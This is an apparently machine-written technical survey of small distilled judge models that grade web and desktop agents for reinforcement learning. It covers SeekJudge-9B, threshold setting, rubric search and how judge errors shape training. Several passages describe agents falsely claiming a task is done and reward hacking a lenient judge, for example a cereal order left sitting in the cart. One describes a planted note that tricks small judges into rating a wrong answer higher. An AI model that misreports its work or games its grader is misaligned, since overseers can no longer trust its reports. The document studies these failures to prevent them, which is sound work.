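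Sun and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *OSReward*. They varied the number of recent screenshots from one to sixteen, and each judge's accuracy moved by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The screenshot result doesn't necessarily contradict the padding test. When a judge starts with only the last screenshot, an extra one may add decisive evidence as well as distraction. In the padding test, the judge already had that evidence, so the additions could hardly help.

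One way around the problem is to pick out the relevant screenshots before judging. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025 with Online-Mind2Web, lists the task's key requirements, selects the screenshots that bear on them, and then gives a verdict with its reasons. They also released a small version, WebJudge-7B, but later comparisons don't make clear how it relates to a larger model. Yang and colleagues list it as a 7B judge, while Wan and colleagues attribute the same scores to "Qwen + o4-mini". OpenAI's o4-mini may have been the teacher, or it may have done part of the judging.

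### Four roles in one model

SeekJudge-9B, from July 2026, puts at most two screenshots into each input. It divides the work among four roles, using the same 9-billion-parameter model with different instructions for each.

The Condense role compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed. A raw action such as "click 128, 453" gives only coordinates, so the Ground role looks at the screenshot and names the button or field at that position. Together, their notes form a written timeline of the attempt.

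The Seek role reads this timeline and decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it chooses one screenshot and writes a question about it. The Analyze role receives only that question and screenshot, and returns its answer to Seek. They can repeat this for up to eight rounds before Seek has to conclude.

In the cereal order, for example, Ground would record a click on "Add to Cart" and Condense would record that the cart now held one item. Seek would find no step in which the agent placed the order. It could generate a question about whether the last screenshot shows an order number, and Analyze would output that it shows only the cart.

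To make the training data, Wan and colleagues ran this whole process with larger models, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for Seek and Gemini-3.0-Flash for the other three roles. They recorded each role's inputs and outputs, which gave 45,416 training samples from about 11,000 trajectories. The student learned all four roles, so it imitates the teacher's questions as well as its judgments. If Gemini misreads a page, the error can also enter the training data, even if DeepSeek reasons correctly from Gemini's output.

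Wan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B for two passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 2,840 updates, which took 41 hours on eight graphics cards. They trained only the language part of the model and froze the image encoder. The student could therefore learn to use the encoder's output better, but the encoder did not get better at detecting small text or faint buttons.

The student gives the attempt seven scores from 0 to 100, including how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence is for success and for failure. It also puts every step into one of nine classes. One class, "false_claim", is for steps where the agent reports an incomplete task as done and no earlier wrong action caused the failure.

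| Judge | Starting model | Teacher | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World State Model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | About 860 evaluations | Step-by-step analysis, then a verdict |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | Not named | GPT-4.1 | 12,500 attempts | Rationale, then a verdict |
| SeekJudge-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.0-Flash | 11,094 trajectories | Seven scores and a class for each step |
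| OS-Shepherd-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Several strong judges in agreement | 96,600 samples | Rationale, then a verdict |

### Setting the threshold

A judge that writes "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS" has no obvious threshold to set, although a developer could sample several verdicts and require most of them to be positive. SeekJudge produces seven scores, which do need a threshold. Wan and colleagues trained a small model of 200 shallow decision trees to combine these scores into an estimate between 0 and 1. They constrained the model so that improving any one score could never lower the estimate.

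An attempt passes if the estimate is at least 0.374. Wan and colleagues chose this value to maximize Youden's J,

J = recall + (share of failures that the judge rejects) − 1

which counts errors on successes and errors on failures equally. If the estimates are accurate probabilities, the best threshold by this measure is simply the share of successes in the data. That would explain why the value is well below one half.

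A developer who cares more about false passes should set the threshold higher. If a false pass costs c₁ and a missed success costs c₂, the cheapest rule is to pass an attempt when its probability of success exceeds

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If false passes were three times as harmful as false failures, the threshold would be 0.75. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, which has to be checked on trajectories with trusted labels. Those trajectories should be separate from the ones used to report the judge's accuracy. Wan and colleagues fitted their combining model on the same three benchmarks they report results for, but when they refitted it with one group of trajectories held out at a time, the F1 scores changed by at most 1.6 points.

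For reinforcement learning they drop the threshold and use the estimate S directly, together with the average of the step scores s:

R = S + 2 × mean(s)

A step that completes part of the task scores +0.15, a wrong action or a false claim scores −0.15, and an ordinary correct step scores 0. In a ten-step attempt with two completed parts and eight ordinary steps, the average is 0.03, so the steps add only 0.06 to the reward. This can still separate two attempts with nearly equal estimates. Each attempt still gets a single reward.

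This version of the estimate uses only five of the seven scores. The other two describe whether the task is impossible or ambiguous, which is the same for every attempt at a task, so they can't help GRPO rank the attempts. Wan and colleagues fitted this version on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agent, with labels from rule-based checks, and then kept it fixed.

### Changing the rubric instead of the weights

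A developer can also leave the judge's weights alone and improve its rubric, the written instructions that define what counts as success. For a judge J with fixed weights, a rubric ρ and n labeled trajectories, the aim is to find the rubric that gives the most correct verdicts:

maximize over ρ: (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J(xᵢ; ρ) = yᵢ]

The term in the sum is 1 when the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The rubric is text and has no gradient, so another language model usually searches for a better version. It reads the cases that the judge got wrong, rewrites the rubric, and tests the new version on the labeled trajectories.

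Wan and colleagues did something similar before they trained SeekJudge-9B. A person labeled about 20 trajectories with the seven scores and the step classes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with a draft rubric, read its failures and revised the rubric. A separate search improved the instructions for Seek, which cover what to ask and when to stop. In that search, Claude Code compared the results with progress descriptions that Codex had written for about 1,000 trajectories.

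The resulting rubric has rules aimed at particular mistakes. Under one rule, an action on the wrong target provides no evidence of success, however well the agent carried it out. Under another, an agent's unverified claim isn't positive evidence by itself. People can read and dispute these rules, which they can't do with a change in billions of weights. If a team decides that a full cart should never count as a purchase, it can add a sentence to the rubric and rerun the judge the same day.

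Twenty labeled trajectories are far too few to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter model, but they may be enough to expose a vague definition in a rubric. They are not enough to tell two good rubrics apart. A judge that gets 18 of 20 right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A search that tries many rubrics on the same 20 cases may also pick one that happens to suit those cases, so a developer should test the chosen rubric on other trajectories.

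A better rubric won't help much if the judge can't read the page reliably. When Wan and colleagues gave the finished instructions to an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, it still passed many failures. Its precision on AgentRewardBench was 46.3%, compared with 74.2% for SeekJudge-9B, though part of that gap may come from SeekJudge-9B's newer base model. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the starting model and judging protocol the same. Training raised the share of failures that the 9B judge caught from 59.9% to 86.0%, but the trained judge also accepted fewer of the real successes.

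The two methods work well together. Wan and colleagues improved the rubric first, when each change required only another run on a few trajectories, and then used it to produce the 11,000 teacher records. Any mistake left in the rubric would have affected all of them, and correcting it would have meant running the teachers again and retraining the student.

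## How much accuracy the small judge loses

A student judge can lose accuracy because its teacher's verdicts differ from people's on some attempts, and because its own verdicts differ from the teacher's on others.

### From teacher agreement to human agreement

Take the earlier example, in which the teacher gives the human verdict on 85 of 100 attempts and the student gives the teacher's verdict on 90. There are only two possible verdicts, so the student is wrong whenever it departs from a correct teacher and right whenever it departs from a mistaken one. Let x be the number of its 10 departures that fall on the teacher's 15 mistakes. The student then loses 10 − x correct verdicts and gains x, so the number of attempts on which it matches people is

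85 − (10 − x) + x = 75 + 2x

The student matches people on 75 to 95 cases, depending on how many of its 10 departures from the teacher fall on the teacher's mistakes. If the departures are unrelated to those mistakes, 15% of them (1.5 on average) fall on a mistake, and the student matches people on 78 cases.

The student is as accurate as its teacher only if half of its disagreements with the teacher correct a mistake. That could happen, because attempts that are hard to judge may both mislead the teacher and make the student's verdict unstable. But a student that has learned its teacher's leniency won't correct the mistakes that leniency causes. Telling which effect is stronger requires human labels.

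The 85% in this example is realistic. Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every attempt by six agents on Online-Mind2Web, with a third person resolving disagreements. WebJudge matched the human verdict on 83.6% of attempts with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. The older method of Pan and colleagues, which uses only the last screenshot, agreed with the human verdict about 79% of the time with either model.

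These percentages make the judges look better than they are, because four of the six agents succeeded only about 30% of the time. A judge that marked every attempt by those agents as a failure would agree with people about 70% of the time. One GPT-4o judge in the comparison, from an earlier project called AgentTrek, averaged 66.9% on three agents, below the 70.4% it would have scored by marking every attempt as a failure.

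### What the OpenWebRL test measures

Yang and colleagues tested OpenWebRL-Judge-8B on 500 held-out attempts from different stages of training, using GPT-4.1's verdicts as the labels. The student agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and its F1 was 92.1%. It beat GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B and WebJudge-7B on both measures, though some of those judges had strong precision or strong recall.

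The comparison favors the student because it was trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts and then scored on how well it matched them. When GPT-4.1 made a mistake, the student got credit for repeating it, while other judges were marked wrong for giving the correct verdict.

The student and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 51 attempts. Given the F1 of 92.1%, both must have passed about 297 attempts and both failed about 152. GPT-4.1 therefore passed between 59% and 70% of the attempts. A judge that passed every attempt would have agreed with GPT-4.1 at that same rate, and the student agreed with it much more often.

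We can't tell from the scores how many of the 51 disagreements went each way. If the student passed all 51 and GPT-4.1 failed them, the student accepted a quarter of the attempts that its teacher rejected. If the student failed all 51 and GPT-4.1 passed them, the student accepted none of the attempts its teacher rejected, but missed about 15% of the teacher's successes. Accuracy and F1 would be the same in both cases, but the two judges would be very different to train an agent with.

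No person labeled the 500 attempts, so these results don't show whether GPT-4.1 was right. If GPT-4.1 agrees with people about as often as WebJudge does, the student could agree with people about 75% to 95% of the time, as in the example.

### Against expert labels

AgentRewardBench can test a student more directly. Lù and colleagues had six experts, all web-agent researchers, review the screenshots, actions and reasoning in each trajectory. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck in a loop. When the screenshots weren't enough, the experts could open the website, which a judge that sees only the recorded trajectory can't do. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

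| Judge | Source of the final verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | A program for each task | 83.8 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| Prompted judge of Lù and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 |
| WebJudge (GPT-4o) | GPT-4o | 73.7 | – | – |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | o4-mini | 82.0 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| WebJudge-7B | o4-mini, after a 7B model picks screenshots | 75.7 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
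| World State Model | 7B student | 71.2 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 9B student | 74.2 | 79.2 | 76.6 |

WebJudge-7B reached its 75.7% precision with help from a larger model. Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do one step of WebJudge's work, describing each screenshot and rating its relevance from 1 to 5. Its training data came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B doing the same step. A larger model still lists the task's requirements and gives the verdict. Wan and colleagues label the judge "Qwen + o4-mini", after both models. The 75.7% is therefore evidence about a distilled screenshot picker, and only weak evidence of how well a 7B model can judge by itself.

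The small model seems to lose no accuracy when it is used to pick screenshots. When it replaced o4-mini for this task, precision on AgentRewardBench fell by 6.3 points and recall rose by 10.2. On Online-Mind2Web, agreement with humans rose from 85.7% to 87.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Agreement also rose for each of the three agents whose attempts were not in the training data.

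SeekJudge-9B has the highest F1 in the table, 9.5 points above the rule-based checks. It finds far more of the real successes than the checks do, but its precision is much worse. About 26 of every 100 attempts it passes are failures, compared with about 16 for the checks. Its F1 is 0.7 points higher than the prompted GPT-4o judge's, a difference too small to mean anything, though its precision is 4.4 points higher. GPT-4o is also an old model, so matching it is a modest result.

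In the *SEAgent* tests, the World State Model's precision with all the screenshots was only half a point below that of its teacher, GPT-4o. (The table has the slightly lower figure that Wan and colleagues quote for the World State Model.) That is a small loss for a 7-billion-parameter model, at least in precision.

A judge's estimate of an agent's success rate can be nearly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. WebJudge-7B's success rates for different agents were within 6 points of the experts' on average. Yet about a quarter of the attempts it passed had failed, and it rejected 42% of the successful ones. These errors partly cancel in the success rate, but training uses each verdict separately.

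Precision also varies a lot between the task collections in AgentRewardBench. WebJudge-7B's precision was 100% on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, 77.5% on WebArena, and 66.7% on VisualWebArena, the image-based set that includes the cereal order. The prompted GPT-4o judge's precision fell in the same order, from 94.6% to 63.0%. A developer whose tasks depend on images should expect precision closer to the lower figures.

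Another result suggests why judges pass so many failures. Lù and colleagues ran a GPT-4o mini judge with different views of the final page:

- With the accessibility tree, its precision was 61.5% and its recall 86.1%.
- With the screenshot, its precision was 64.5% and its recall 78.3%.
- With no view of the page at all, its precision was 60.7% and its recall 73.9%.

Without the page, the judge missed more successes, but the share of its passes that were wrong barely changed. The judge apparently relied mostly on the agent's record of its own actions and reasoning, which looks much the same whether the agent finished the order or stopped at the cart.

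### Cases that people find hard

Some of the remaining error comes from attempts that are hard for anyone to judge. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, a set of 278 tasks in 177 applications, from such attempts. They ran SeekJudge with its large teacher models over a bigger pool and kept the attempts for which the models found no good evidence of either success or failure. An independent human expert scored an F1 of 82.2 against the final labels, so a judge that scores 74 is about 8 points behind the expert.

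The expert's precision, recall and overall agreement fit only one split of the labels, 145 successes and 133 failures. From this split, we can calculate how many failures each judge marked as successes.

| Judge on CUAStepBench | Precision | Recall | F1 | Failures wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 23% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 11% |
| SeekJudge with large models | 64.0 | 90.3 | 74.9 | 55% |
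| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 40% |
| SeekJudge with untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6 | 96.4 | 71.3 | 81% |
| A judge that passes everything | 52.2 | 100.0 | 68.6 | 100% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74.2 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 24% |

F1 is a poor guide here because it doesn't count correctly rejected failures, so a very lenient judge can score well when about half the attempts succeed. OS-Shepherd-9B wrongly passes only 24% of failures, about the same as the human expert, but its F1 is slightly lower than that of a judge that passes everything. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly passes 81% of failures and still gets a higher F1 than OS-Shepherd-9B. For a judge that will supply rewards, the last column and recall are more useful together.

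SeekJudge-9B is only 0.7 points of F1 behind the version with large models. It passes fewer failed attempts, but also fewer successful ones. The large models are nearly the same as the student's teachers, except that the DeepSeek model in the Seek role is newer than the one that produced the training data. Wan and colleagues kept the attempts that the teachers were least sure about, which works against the large models, so the teachers' lead may well be larger on ordinary attempts.

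*CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, examines why judges misgrade attempts. Its 272 human-labeled attempts at desktop tasks come from seven agents, and 139 succeeded. The team excluded tasks that no agent completed or that nearly all of them did. They attributed 35.8% of 53 wrong judgments to faulty reasoning and 30.2% to misreading the screen. General vision-language models were better judges than models specialized in operating computers. The team suspects that heavy training on computer use makes a model worse at following instructions for other jobs, such as grading.

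The same researchers got much better results from an ensemble that requires a unanimous vote across models and prompts. Its precision was 89.8%, and 93.3% of the attempts it rejected were real failures. The ensemble probably gives no verdict when the votes disagree, which would explain how both figures can be so high. Missing verdicts are acceptable when filtering a training set, but a reinforcement learning run has to handle every attempt, even if it only discards the disputed ones.

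### Where to set the threshold

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can matter for a small model. It covers "decision models", which read a text and a question and return a probability for each possible answer without generating text. One of them, Kev-4B, has 4 billion parameters.

Kev-4B is the right size for a small judge, but it is a general classifier rather than a distilled web judge. According to Subramanian, its developer started from Qwen3.5-4B-Base and trained it on public classification datasets, generated records about policies and rules, consumer complaints, and data about software tools. The training data included no human preference labels. Kev-4B's scores therefore show what a small model can do without training on web trajectories.

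Subramanian tested Kev-4B on 292 trajectories from AgentRewardBench, 32% of them successful. The model received the instruction, the list of steps with shortened reasoning, and a text outline of the final page, but no screenshots. Its AUROC was 0.887. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. On the same trajectories, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.874, GPT-5.6 with reasoning 0.918, and Claude Opus 5.5 0.933.

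At a threshold of 0.5, Kev-4B had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%. It gave 124 passes, 81 to successes and 43 to failures. Its F1 of 75.0 was higher than any large model's, including Opus 5.5's. The large models were stricter, with precision from 77% to 89% and recall from 35% to 65%.

Subramanian then raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched the 81.8% of GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Recall fell to 29.3%. Kev-4B passed 33 attempts, of which 27 were successes and 6 were failures. The higher threshold eliminated 37 false passes, but it also rejected 54 of the 81 successes Kev-4B had previously passed.

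This can happen to a model with a good AUROC because AUROC averages over all pairs of successes and failures, including the many that are easy to rank. Precision at a strict threshold depends on the few failures with the highest scores. If a model scores some failures nearly as high as its top-scoring successes, a threshold strict enough to exclude those failures also excludes most of the successes. The 29.3% figure is uncertain because it depends on a handful of attempts, but a recall that low would be a serious problem for anyone who needs few false passes.

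A threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary. When Kev-4B estimated the probability that an agent had caused side effects, its estimates never exceeded 0.425, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss all 19 cases the experts marked.

SeekJudge-9B has a higher AUROC on AgentRewardBench, 0.935, about the same as Opus 5.5 in Subramanian's test. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples and inputs, and Wan and colleagues fitted SeekJudge's scoring partly on this benchmark. On the hard cases of CUAStepBench, its AUROC drops to 0.808. Wan and colleagues also compare judges at equal false-pass rates, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the comparison. At the same false-pass rate on AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge-9B found 80% of successes and the World State Model found 72%.

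Part of Kev-4B's weakness may come from answering without reasoning. Subramanian tested this on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the correct one of two answers to a question. Kev-4B got 68.3% right when it worked through a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model of the same size and family, got 65.6% when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it could reason first. The result supports having a student judge write its reasons before its verdict, as most of the distilled web judges do. However, these are not web tasks, and reading a screenshot is a different skill from checking an argument.

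Some small models in the study were also easy to mislead. Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer, claiming that someone had verified it and that the evaluator should rate it higher. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 77.3% of those of Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning, but at most 2.3% for each of the four large models. Some other decision models resisted it almost completely, so small size alone doesn't explain the weakness. A web agent's judge also reads the agent's final answer, and ordinary accuracy tests don't include answers written to influence the judge.

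### The same judge with a weaker agent

Even with a fixed threshold, precision changes with the agent. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, r is the judge's recall and f is the share of failures it wrongly passes, then

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

A judge with 90% recall that wrongly passes 10% of failures is 90% accurate whatever the agent's success rate, but its precision falls when the agent succeeds less often. If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, the judge passes 450 successes and 50 failures, so its precision is 90%. If a weaker agent succeeds on only a tenth of them, the judge passes 90 successes and 90 failures, so its precision is 50% and half of the rewards go to failures.

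At its 0.5 threshold, Kev-4B wrongly passed 43 of about 200 failed attempts. If its error rates stayed the same, Kev-4B's precision would be about 80% instead of 65% for an agent that succeeds half the time, and about 31% for an agent that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts.

Precision measured on a benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to a training run with a different success rate. Recall and the rate of false passes carry over better, but they also depend on how hard the attempts are to judge. SeekJudge-9B wrongly passed 40% of failures on CUAStepBench, but only roughly 13% on AgentRewardBench, if successes are about as common in the full test set as in Subramanian's sample.

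The success rate also changes during training. Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent completed 32% of Online-Mind2Web tasks before training, 47% after imitating demonstrations and 67% after reinforcement learning. A judge with the 90% and 10% rates above would have a precision of 81%, 89% and 95% at those three points. Imitating demonstrations first therefore has the side benefit of making fewer of the early rewards wrong.

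An average like this doesn't show how much less precise the judge is on the hardest tasks. Xue and colleagues found that the success rate of the six agents they tested was on average 47 percentage points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. On a task that the policy completes once in ten attempts, half of the attempts this judge passes would still be failures, even late in a run when the overall precision looks good.

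Measuring the judge's precision in a particular run requires people to check a sample of the attempts it passed. If they check 100 and find 80 real successes, the true precision is probably between 72% and 88%. The sample has to come from the current policy, and separate samples for hard and easy tasks are worth drawing.

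## What the judge's errors do to the agent trained on it

During training, each wrong verdict changes the policy a little. Whether those changes add up depends on whether the errors are random or correlate with something the agent does.

### Random errors slow learning

Suppose the policy completes a task with probability p. The judge passes a successful attempt with probability t, its recall, and a failed attempt with probability f, its false-pass rate. If the two rates are the same for every attempt, the expected reward is

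E[r] = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

The policy can't change the constant term f, so it can increase its expected reward only by raising its true success rate, p. Any increase in p raises expected reward by t − f times that increase. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an agent that improves from 20% to 30% success raises its expected reward from 0.26 to 0.34, a gain of 0.08 rather than 0.10.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same formula, written in terms of failures, and work out what it means for GRPO. On average, the advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

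(t − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. If t is larger than f, the policy improves, and random errors mainly make it improve more slowly. If the two are equal, it drifts. If f is larger, it learns to fail. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward, and learning did reverse at about the point where t equals f.

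The slowdown is worse on hard tasks. For a task the agent completes 20% of the time, the judge above shrinks the advantage gap from 2.5 to 1.8. At a 5% success rate, the gap halves, from 4.6 to 2.3.

t − f is Youden's J, which Wan and colleagues maximized when they set SeekJudge's threshold. On their hard cases, it is about 0.41 for SeekJudge-9B and about 0.15 for the same framework with an untrained model. Both values are positive, so if the errors were random, either judge could eventually train a good agent.

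### Eight failed attempts

GRPO learns from small groups, where averages are less of a comfort. Suppose the policy tries a task eight times and fails every time. A perfect judge gives eight zeros, so the group teaches nothing. If the judge passes each failure with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

So more than half of these groups now push the policy towards a failure. They usually contain just one false pass, which gets an advantage of +2.65 while the other seven attempts get −0.38. When half the attempts in a group pass, each pass gets an advantage of only +1. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to a lone pass, which is always an error on a task the agent never completes.

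If the errors are random, each of the eight failures is equally likely to get the pass, and the pushes cancel out over many groups, leaving noise and wasted training. Yang and colleagues use groups of five and collect attempts until they have 48 groups with mixed rewards. In a group of five failures, the chance of a false pass is 41%. Suppose the agent can't do half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. With the judge above, about 30% of the groups in each batch would come from the impossible tasks and carry no information.

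Missed successes do similar damage. If all eight attempts succeed and the judge has 90% recall, there is again a 57% chance that it fails at least one. If it fails only one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update pushes the policy away from a correct attempt. This becomes more common late in training, when most attempts succeed. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the share of failures eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/time if the judge misses some successes, and to 1/time² if it misses none.

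### Errors that follow a behavior

The picture changes if some kinds of failure pass more often than others. In the cereal order, for example, the agent can stop at the cart and claim to have bought the box. Suppose the judge passes this 70% of the time, passes other failures 10% of the time, and passes real purchases 90% of the time. If the agent tries to check out instead and succeeds with probability s, its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8s. Stopping at the cart pays better whenever

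0.7 > 0.1 + 0.8s, or s < 0.75

An agent that could complete the purchase two times in three would therefore earn more reward by not trying. The judge's errors don't average out, because it wrongly passes the same behavior in group after group.

An accuracy test before training could easily miss this. If only 2% of failed attempts end with a false claim about the cart, the judge's overall false-pass rate is 11.2%, barely above the 10% for other failures. Once the policy learns to end half of its failures that way, the rate rises to 40%, although the judge hasn't changed. Even then, t − f is 0.5, while the agent is learning not to buy. The condition that t exceed f guarantees progress only if all failures are equally likely to pass. Rad and colleagues also note that both rates may drift as the policy changes. If they do, the equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

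Reward hacking arises this way, even if the agent never plans any deception. It can happen whenever some attempts fail by chance in a way that the judge passes more reliably than honest work.

### Experiments with added noise

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tests random errors by deliberately corrupting a reliable reward while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over three runs and six benchmarks, GRPO scores 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 when 10% of correct answers lose their reward, and 46.8 when 10% of wrong answers gain one. This supports putting precision first, though the differences are small and the tasks don't involve web agents.

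Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on short Python exercises and varied both the rate and the pattern of the verifier's errors. The reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. It was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 with a clean signal. The peak was 0.891 when they reversed all the test results for a whole group of attempts 10% of the time, and 0.864 when they reversed the results of individual attempts at the same rate.

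Reversing every grade in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens 10% of the time, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% as large as it would be with correct grades, and it points in the same direction. Reversing the grades of single attempts also distorts the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to normalize the group. A web judge that grades each attempt separately probably makes errors more like these single reversals, at least when its errors are random.

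Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the agent peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter one, it reached only 0.704, a loss about five times that from reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts. Each figure comes from a single run, and the small verifier may have made more errors, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern of its errors. It is still a reason not to read the paper's title too generously, because the artificial noise was redrawn each time a problem came up and so created no persistent errors for the policy to exploit.

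If a developer knows t and f, the standard correction is to subtract f from the reward and divide by t − f, which makes the expected reward equal to p again. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests this and a related method on mathematics problems, with a 10% false-pass rate and 20% of successes missed. Both methods bring GRPO's results close to those of training with clean rewards. Plain GRPO cancels any constant shift or scaling of the rewards in a group, so the benefit must depend on how the correction enters the update. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two rates from a small labeled set, which is closer to what a developer could do in practice. On a set of programming problems, its correction raised one small model's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

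Neither correction would help with the cereal order, because both subtract the same f from every attempt. The agent that stops at the cart still gets a higher reward than the one that tries to check out. To fix that, the developer needs to know which failures the judge is most likely to pass.

### GPT-4.1 against its student

Yang and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter agent with GPT-4.1 as the judge and another with OpenWebRL-Judge-8B, a smaller model distilled from GPT-4.1. Both started from the same agent, which had already been trained to imitate demonstrations. The scores are success rates in percent.

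| Benchmark | Tasks | Scoring model | Before RL | GPT-4.1 judge | Distilled judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 595 | GPT-4o | 60.2 | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | o4-mini | 47.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepShop | 150 | GPT-4o | 48.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Average | | | 52.0 | 68.4 | 68.3 |

The averages are almost identical only because the agent trained with GPT-4.1 leads by 5.2 points on WebVoyager and the one trained with the student leads by 4.7 points on DeepShop. The averages count the three benchmarks equally, although WebVoyager has four times as many tasks as DeepShop. Counting every task equally gives 70.6% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 and 68.4% for the one trained with the student.

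These results don't establish a difference between the judges. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 5 points on WebVoyager, 7.5 on Online-Mind2Web and 11 on DeepShop. Only the WebVoyager gap is borderline. Each result also seems to come from a single training run, and other training choices change the scores by similar amounts. For example, an agent that trained only on attempts of up to 30 steps, without an earlier stage of shorter ones, scored 66.7% on WebVoyager. The matching averages don't prove that the judges are equally good either. The margin of error on the difference between the averages is about 5 points, so using the student as the judge could lower or raise the agent's success rate by a few points.

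The comparison does rule out a large loss. Both agents improved by about 16 points on average. The student disagreed with GPT-4.1 on about one attempt in ten, but this did no obvious harm.

The scores are themselves verdicts from language models, GPT-4o on WebVoyager and DeepShop and o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web. Using judges other than GPT-4.1 helps, since an agent that had learned to satisfy GPT-4.1 in particular might not satisfy them. But all three models come from the same company, and GPT-4o is known to pass many failed attempts. If GPT-4.1 has a similar weakness, both agents could have learned to exploit it in ways that still raise their test scores somewhat. For Online-Mind2Web, Yang and colleagues use the grading procedure from AgentTrek, which agreed poorly with people when Xue and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o. It may well do better with o4-mini, but human verdicts on a sample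 of each agent's attempts would be stronger evidence than another automatic score.

### An undistilled judge

Yang and colleagues also trained an agent using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, without first training that model to judge. This agent earned higher rewards during training than the others, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was substantially lower. With the distilled judge, the reward and success-rate curves both stayed close to those of the GPT-4.1 run. GPT-4.1 also scored the success rates, which favors the distilled judge because GPT-4.1 was its teacher.

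Yang and colleagues call the result reward hacking, which is probably right, but a higher reward alone doesn't prove it. A lenient judge passes more attempts from the start, and the agent learns slowly if t − f is small, so random errors could produce some of the same pattern. Overfitting can also make training reward diverge from test success. When Yang and colleagues reused each batch of attempts for three rounds of updates instead of two, training reward stayed high while evaluation success peaked early and then declined.

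*SEAgent*, which trains agents on desktop software, reports numbers for a similar comparison. Sun and colleagues trained an agent to use the code editor VS Code, with rewards from two judges. The agent started at 13.0% success. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter World State Model as the judge, GRPO raised this to 34.8%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times as large but had not been trained as a judge, the agent ended at 11.6%.

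When the 72B model read all the screenshots of an attempt, its precision on professional and office software was 25.6%, so about three in four of the attempts it passed had actually failed. The distilled World State Model's precision was 69.3%. The 72B model's size didn't make up for its lack of training on this task. The test was small, however. The agents' success rates seem to come from 23 tasks attempted three times each, which would mean 24 successes in 69 attempts with the World State Model as judge and 8 with the 72B model.

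In that experiment, the judge labeled individual steps, which gives more information than one verdict per attempt. Sun and colleagues also tried the World State Model as a plain outcome reward model, using WebRL's learning method. The agents' average success rate across five programs, including VS Code, rose from 11.3% to 21.8%. When the researchers used step labels and their own learning method, it rose to 32.2%. A small distilled judge therefore gave useful outcome rewards outside the browser too, although it was trained only on attempts in Chrome.

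### Against rule-based rewards

Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge-9B with the programs that check success in OSWorld. They trained separate agents for browsing in Chrome, editing presentations in Impress and using the operating system. They used two starting models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, for a total of six comparisons. They then scored the agents on held-out tasks using OSWorld's checks.

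| Average test success | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 22.9% | 30.2% |
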